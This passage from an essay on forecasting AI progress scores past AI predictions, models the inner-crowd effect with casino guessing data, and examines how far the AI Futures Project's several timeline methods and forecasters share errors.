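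The same tests should apply to skeptics: a date, an outcome that somebody else can check, and a rival who expected something different. Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions every year, graded people on both sides in Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*. Some of her verdicts:

| Prediction about 2025 | Who made it | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably be smarter than any single human | Elon Musk | Mostly false |
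| AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | False |
| AI will gain abilities that could cause a very serious incident | Miles Brundage, a policy researcher | Likely false |
| No system will solve more than four of a set list of tasks | Gary Marcus | Correct |
| A word puzzle like one she had set, easy for people, will still defeat AI | Taylor herself | False |

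Unlike most people on the list, Marcus made a clear prediction that came true, but it deserves only modest credit. He and Brundage had chosen the tasks with 2027 in mind, so few of his opponents were committed to expecting a system to solve five of them in 2025. Predicting that something won't happen within a year is usually safe, which is why the rule of no change did so well in the tournament. The many failures on the other side are also weaker evidence against that side than they seem because, as Taylor notes, most people who make striking predictions about the next year expect a lot of AI.

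The bold predictions that failed were mostly about broad milestones, such as AI outdoing any human. Forecasts of measurable quantities have more often been too low, as with the tournament's test scores and the AI companies' revenue. Cautious forecasters have continued to guess too low in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a personal forecast, made in mid-January, of how long a software task AI would be able to handle by the end of the year. By early March, the forecast looked clearly too low.

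Some skeptics have made dated predictions for the next few years. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written against *AI 2027*, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. Someone will have to judge the second prediction, since people differ about what is scary. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change over decades can't be proved wrong soon, and neither can Yudkowsky's warnings, which give no year. There are already signs that people will dispute how to score Narayanan and Kapoor's more testable claim, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. In early 2026 the institute's panel asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on a forecasting test. Good Judgment, a company built around superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*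 (2026) that the published summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did.

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics who called Yudkowsky and Soares's case unfalsifiable, has made the most useful of these predictions. He expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct, judging by the general mood, until around 2029. But he doesn't expect the share of Americans in the labour force to fall by more than half by then, or the US economy to grow by more than 15% in any year from 2025 to 2029. If he is right, good scores for *AI 2027* over the next two years will be weak evidence of whether it or Barnett is right about where AI is heading, and economic statistics will be much stronger evidence.

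## Whether one person's many methods can replace many people

The scores so far don't identify one AI forecaster to trust, so a reader might prefer to combine several. In Tetlock's study, averaging forecasts brought the hedgehogs level with the foxes. A fox may hope to get the same benefit alone by working out an answer in several ways and averaging the results. Psychologists have studied the simplest version of this, called the inner crowd, in which one person makes several estimates of the same quantity and averages them. This usually improves accuracy, but by much less than averaging the estimates of different people.

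### Why a second guess is worth less than a second person

*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) uses a model in which an estimate can go wrong in three ways. For example, people might be guessing how many objects are in a jar.

- Shared bias is the average error of everyone who might guess. If the shape of the jar makes it look fuller than it is, the whole crowd guesses too high.
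- Idiosyncratic bias is the steady error peculiar to one person, such as a habit of underestimating depth. It varies between people with variance T.
- Random noise is whatever changes from one guess to the next by the same person. It has variance S.

With b for the shared bias, the expected squared error of a single guess is b² + T + S. If one person makes k guesses and averages them, only the noise shrinks:

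b² + T + S/k

If N people make one guess each, their idiosyncratic biases partly cancel out too:

b² + (T + S)/N

To find how many people an inner crowd is worth, let k grow without limit, so that the first expression falls to b² + T, and find the N that makes the second equal to it. The shared bias appears on both sides and cancels. That leaves (T + S)/N = T, so

N = 1 + S/T

If a person's noise is as large as their bias, averaging endless guesses from them is worth averaging one guess each from two people. A forecaster who gives the same answer every time has no noise, so guessing again adds nothing and they are worth one person. The correlation between two guesses by the same person is T/(T + S), so the formula equals 1 divided by that correlation. If the correlation is 0.5, endless guesses are worth two people, and if it is 0.8, they are worth 1.25.

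In principle, an inner crowd can match a real one. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, by Herzog and Hertwig, describes an experiment from the 1930s in which the psychologist J. Stroop asked people to rank weights by heaviness, in some cases up to 50 times. Averaging one person's rankings improved accuracy as much as averaging different people's. The weights looked identical, so nobody could remember an earlier ranking and repeat it, which made each attempt nearly independent of the others. Herzog and Hertwig found no other study in which the inner crowd did as well as a real crowd of the same size.

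### Guessing the contents of a champagne glass

The largest test took place in a chain of Dutch casinos. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors could guess the number of objects in a transparent container, and those with the closest guesses shared €100,000. Many people entered several times. This gave van Dolder and van den Assem about 1.2 million guesses to analyse.

The researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale, which treats guessing half the true number and guessing double as equally wrong. In 2013, among players who guessed more than once, the average squared error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. They then calculated how many different people's guesses would have to be averaged to match the accuracy of averaging unlimited guesses from one person.

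| Guesses by one person | Worth, in people |
|---|---|
| In the order the player made them | 1.59 to 2.06 |
| In random order | 1.46 to 1.57 |
| In random order, typically more than six days apart | 1.65 to 1.75 |
| With unlimited time between guesses (from a fitted model) | 1.75 to 1.99 |

The first row is higher than the second because players improved with practice or perhaps talked to each other, neither of which is an effect of averaging. Putting the guesses in random order removes that advantage. A value of about 1.5 means that T is about twice S. With T = 2 and S = 1, the model predicts that five guesses are worth 1.36 people and ten are worth 1.43. The casino figures were 1.34 to 1.41 and 1.43 to 1.49, so the model fits well. Most of the possible gain from an inner crowd comes from the first few guesses.

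Averaging two guesses from the same player reduced error more when the player waited between them. When players entered both guesses at once, the correlation between the guesses was above 0.8, and averaging cut the squared error by 16% to 18%. When more than five weeks separated the guesses, averaging cut it by about 30%. The correlation settled at around 0.5 after several weeks, and the part that faded halved about every eight days. But players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways, and van Dolder and van den Assem mention an earlier preregistered replication that found no benefit from delay.

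Averaging more guesses doesn't remove a bias they share. In 2015 more than 160,000 people took part, but the geometric mean of all the guesses, the usual average for numbers on a logarithmic scale, was 86% too high and was more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses.

*Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, an informal test on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points the same way. Nearly 7,000 readers estimated the distance from Paris to Moscow twice. Their typical error was 918 km on the first guess. Averaging each reader's guess with a random stranger's reduced the error to 714 km. Averaging a reader's own two guesses gave an error of 916 km with the ordinary average and 940 km with the geometric one. The test used a single question, and the blogger chose how to average after seeing the results, so the exact figures matter less than how much more a second person helped than a second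 guess.

Van Dolder and van den Assem expect averaging one person's estimates to help even less outside the casino. Their players all looked at the same glass and differed mainly in eyesight, skill at geometry and understanding of the task. People who forecast AI also differ in training, employer, friends and theory, which add to each person's idiosyncratic bias.

### Adding methods to the model

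Van Dolder and van den Assem's model has no separate term for methods. If one player always counted a layer and multiplied while another estimated by eye, the model would treat the difference between their approaches as idiosyncratic bias. A fox claims to do better than guessing twice by approaching the question in different ways, so a fair test of the claim needs a fourth source of error. We can call this method error, with variance M, and assume that everyone who uses a method shares its error.

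Nobody has measured M for AI forecasts. For illustration, let T = 2 and S = 1, as in the casino, and let M = 2. This example leaves out the shared bias. Averaging divides idiosyncratic bias by the number of people, method error by the number of methods, and noise by the number of estimates.

| Arrangement | Idiosyncratic bias | Method error | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one method, one estimate | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
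| One person, one method, four estimates | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| One person, four methods | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Four people sharing one method | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Four people, each with a different method | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The fox is right that using four methods is much better than using one method four times, but one person using four methods brings the same biases to all of them. The same forecaster decides which evidence to put into each method, which colleagues to believe and how to settle each doubtful number, so a leaning towards early dates can affect all four estimates. Four people who share a method correct one another's leanings, but if the method is flawed they are all wrong in the same direction, and their agreement looks reassuring.

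These two arrangements tie at 2.75 only because T and M are equal here. If M were 0.5, one person using four methods would have an error of 2.375, and four people sharing one method would have an error of 1.25. At the original value of M, one person can't get below 2 with any number of methods, whereas three people using a different method each have an error of 1.67. Four people using a different method each have an error of 1.25, and having all four use all four methods takes four times the work but only reduces the error to 1.06.

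The table assumes that the methods' errors are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.5 because the methods share some data, the method error for one person with four methods rises from 0.5 to 1.25 and the total from 2.75 to 3.5. Many arguments that rest on one premise have the same problem. But the model may overstate the lone fox's error, because someone who overestimates AI companies' revenue might underestimate their software, and some of that person's bias would then cancel out across methods.

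### Trying to disagree with oneself

If the trouble with a second guess is that it resembles the first, people might do better by deliberately thinking differently. Herzog and Hertwig call this "dialectical bootstrapping". They ask people to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether those reasons make it too high or too low, and use this to make a new estimate. In their experiments, this made the errors of the two estimates overlap less and increased the gain from averaging.

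They also found that people use the second estimate poorly. Many choose whichever of the two looks better, when they would do better by always taking the average. In one of their studies, even someone who could always tell which of their two sets of answers was more accurate overall would have gained nothing by choosing it. But the evidence they reviewed was mixed, and the only study of confidence judgments they knew of found no benefit from the inner crowd. That is discouraging, since most forecasts about AI risk are probabilities.

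How people are prompted for a second guess matters a good deal. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine studies in which 8,465 people mostly estimated what percentage of others had some habit or preference. In a typical study, half of the participants had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before they guessed again. In the first five studies, the average of the two guesses beat the first guess 47% to 55% of the time when people simply guessed again, and 46% to 50% of the time when they answered the question first. The question made the average slightly worse, and even without it the benefit of averaging was small.

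To see why, suppose the true answer is 50 and someone's first guess is 45. Averaging helps only if the second guess lies between 45 and 65. Most of the true answers in these studies were near the middle of the scale, and about three-quarters of first guesses were too far from the middle. People who simply guessed again tended to move back towards it, which was usually the right direction. People who had to decide whether they had been too high or too low were more likely to move further away.

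When Gaertig and Simmons included questions with extreme answers, such as how many people had tried bungee jumping (5%) or owned a television (95%), the effect reversed on those questions. First guesses about very common or very rare things tend to be too moderate, so a more extreme second guess helped. For these questions, the average was more accurate than the first guess 57.9% of the time with the extra question and 53.1% without it. For questions with moderate answers, the figures were 47.9% with it and 50.9% without it.

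Another technique is to make the second guess as a friend one often disagrees with would. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* describes five studies with more than 6,000 people, in which averaging the two guesses helped more with this technique than with a plain second guess. Taking the view of a friend who usually agrees was no better than simply guessing again, so the disagreement seems to be what mattered. People who imagined a disagreeing friend anchored less on their first answer and considered more extreme ones.

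Taking the view of a friend who disagrees fails where Gaertig and Simmons's question helps. On a question about what percentage of American adults owned a mobile phone (95%), people who took the friend's view ended up with worse averages. Someone who guesses 90% has little room to disagree upwards and a lot of room to disagree downwards. Deciding whether a guess was too high or too low tends to push people towards the nearer end of the scale, while imagining a disagreement can push them towards the far end.

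Averaging with an imagined opponent can greatly inflate an estimate of a small risk. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1%, a forecaster says 2%, and her imagined opponent says 30%. The average is 16%, so her error grows from one percentage point to 15. If a skeptic from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration started from that group's 0.12% and imagined an opponent from the concerned group at 20%, the arithmetic mean would be about 10%, but the geometric mean would be about 1.5%. For tiny probabilities, the choice of average can therefore matter as much as the choice to average at all.

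Either average makes a skeptic's forecast worse if the skeptics are right and better if the concerned group is right. A skeptic can't know whether the exercise will help without knowing roughly where the answer lies. Averaging with a real pessimist moves the number by the same amount, but a real pessimist may know something the skeptic doesn't, while an imagined one reflects only what the skeptic already believes about pessimists.

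### Three methods in one team

The AI Futures Project is a good case for the model because it revises its forecasts every few months and explains how it arrived at them. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

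The project's model then relied on METR's time horizon, which measures the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that this has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, and people disagree about whether the trend will speed up. In August they added two more methods. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The other is the revenue of the leading AI company, which they extrapolate to a level they guess would correspond to an Automated Coder.

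A simplified version of the uplift method uses Kokotajlo's estimates that AI already makes programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20, and that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027.

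The AI Futures Project reports that all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they did so "independently" and took this as some reason to be more confident. His view has some merit, because the methods draw on sources as different as tests, staff surveys and company accounts. The team had also planned to look at uplift and revenue before it knew what they would imply. In the discussion of the April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters named both as alternatives to METR's trend. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing its numbers.

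But the three methods are not fully independent, because they share one model of AI progress. Each method determines only how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The shared model then projects when AI will become that capable, using the same projections of computing power and the number of human researchers. It measures capability by "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. The team ties this measure to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Suppose a method places the Automated Coder 30 points above today's best score. If the index rises by 15 points a year, as the team assumes it does now, the wait is two years, and if it rises by 10, three years. Any error in this rate moves all three dates in the same direction.

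Halstead adds that the data behind these projections are rough and that the team hadn't updated them since the previous December. Naam's criticism concerns the capability measures themselves. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's horizons and the capabilities index greatly overestimate how long a real research task AI can handle. His evidence comes from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and at an 80% success rate he finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. A constant exaggeration would do the team little harm, because it fits uplift and revenue to the index as it stands. A gap that keeps widening, as Naam says this one does, could make all three methods predict too early a date. (He uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published as much detail as OpenAI,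 so his evidence leaves out a company that matters a great deal here.)

The same people also chose the numbers for every method. The team concedes it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", and Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his own values for it. The forecasters are not independent of one another either. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly out of deference to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo's figure for present uplift also drew on Greenblatt's private estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had in turn judged the pace of progress from METR's horizons.

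Kokotajlo counts a fourth method, which is to compare events with *AI 2027* and adjust the scenario's dates. At 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. He called this another "interesting convergence" and moved his own forecast one month earlier because of it. However, the 75% is based partly on grades for coding task length, revenue and uplift, which the other three methods also extrapolate, so only part of this method's evidence is new.

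Even if the four methods shared no data, their agreement wouldn't show whether the person's own bias is large. In the model with T = 2, M = 2 and S = 1, that bias shifts all four estimates by the same amount, so the spread among them depends only on M and S. The estimates can agree perfectly and still be far off. When they agree closely, that is good evidence that the choice between these methods doesn't matter much, and so that averaging them doesn't improve the estimate much either.

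Forecasts have differed more between people than between methods. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AI that surpasses top experts had not drawn closer together, although Kokotajlo expected that milestone in less than two and a half years. Lifland replied that this was "somewhat concerning". FutureSearch (2025), a group that helped write the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters did. A large idiosyncratic bias would produce gaps like these between people who worked on the same forecasts.

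Whether the team should worry about the gap depends on how it closes. The forecast improves if Kokotajlo and Lifland discover that one of them has overlooked something, but they lose the benefit of averaging two opinions if they converge just to agree. Another commenter preferred forecasting groups to keep a variety of views without pressure to conform, which is good advice as long as someone also averages them.

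Lifland and Halstead both adjust the model's output for what it may have left out. Halstead lowers its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its chance of nearly 90% by January 2035 to 80%. This is a sensible response to error that averaging can't remove. It makes the forecast less overconfident, though it doesn't make the central estimate more accurate.

### When everyone moves at once

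On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now they all expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

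By their own later judgment, the August forecasts had all been too late, even though three methods had agreed. Other experts had erred in the same direction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Counting each of these experts as a separate opinion would have made the slower forecast look much better supported than it was.

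Forecasters aren't at fault for changing their minds together when the evidence is good, and if they had ignored the report they would have been behaving like Tetlock's hedgehogs. But if METR's estimate is wrong, they will all be wrong at once. Outsiders can't easily check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The magazine also describes the people most worried about these risks as a small world. Mowshowitz read the same report and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people are overreacting to it. His disagreement shows that forecasters can draw different conclusions from the report, but he too depends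 on METR for the underlying measurement.

The formula for the inner crowd also applies to such a group. If the errors of different forecasters correlate at 0.5, three of them are worth 1.5 independent forecasters, and however many there are, they are never worth more than 2.

### Measuring the overlap

Nobody has published an estimate of how far the errors of AI forecasters or their methods overlap, but part of it would be easy to measure. Several forecasters would each apply every method separately, choosing their own numbers and writing down a predicted date before seeing anyone else's. The dates would form a grid with a row for each person and a column for each method. If the rows differ more than the columns, T is larger than M and the group should recruit another person, whereas if the columns differ more, it should look for another method. Having everyone repeat the exercise a month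 later, without their notes, would show how much of the variation is noise.

This comparison can be made before an Automated Coder exists, because the true date is the same for every cell and cancels out. The published August results already fill in part of such a grid, and they show more agreement between methods than between people. However, three colleagues who discuss their forecasts every week would make T look too small, so the grid needs people from outside the project, preferably some who expect AI to progress slowly.

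A quicker check is to change a shared assumption, such as the growth of the capabilities index, and see how far each method's date moves. If all three dates shift by about the same amount, the methods are nearly one method with respect to that assumption. The check shows this dependence but not whether the assumption is wrong.

Forecasters can detect a bias they all share only by scoring their forecasts against events. They could use each method to predict figures that come out every few months, such as METR's next measurement, an AI company's revenue or the next staff survey of uplift, and record how often the methods miss in the same direction. They would need many such forecasts to learn much, and methods that make independent errors over three months might still share a large error over three years.

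An outsider can know considerably less than the team and still improve its forecast. If two forecasters' errors are independent and neither leans early or late on average, the plain average of their forecasts has a lower expected squared error than the better forecast, as long as the other's is less than three times as large. For example, if one person using four methods has an expected squared error of 2.75 and an outsider has one of 6, the error of their average is (2.75 + 6)/4 = 2.19.

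The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes many outsiders, and its median expert expects AGI about two decades later than the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect comparable systems. A plain average of the two dates would mean little, because the definitions differ and the panel's forecasts don't assume that development goes as fast as it technically can. The panel's members may also share a bias towards late dates. Van Dolder and van den Assem allow that the inner crowd is useful when only one person knows enough to make an estimate, as can happen in extremely specialised work. A team with inside knowledge of AI companies could claim to be in that position, but to justify leaving out other forecasters, it would need to show that its errors are less than about a third as large as theirs.
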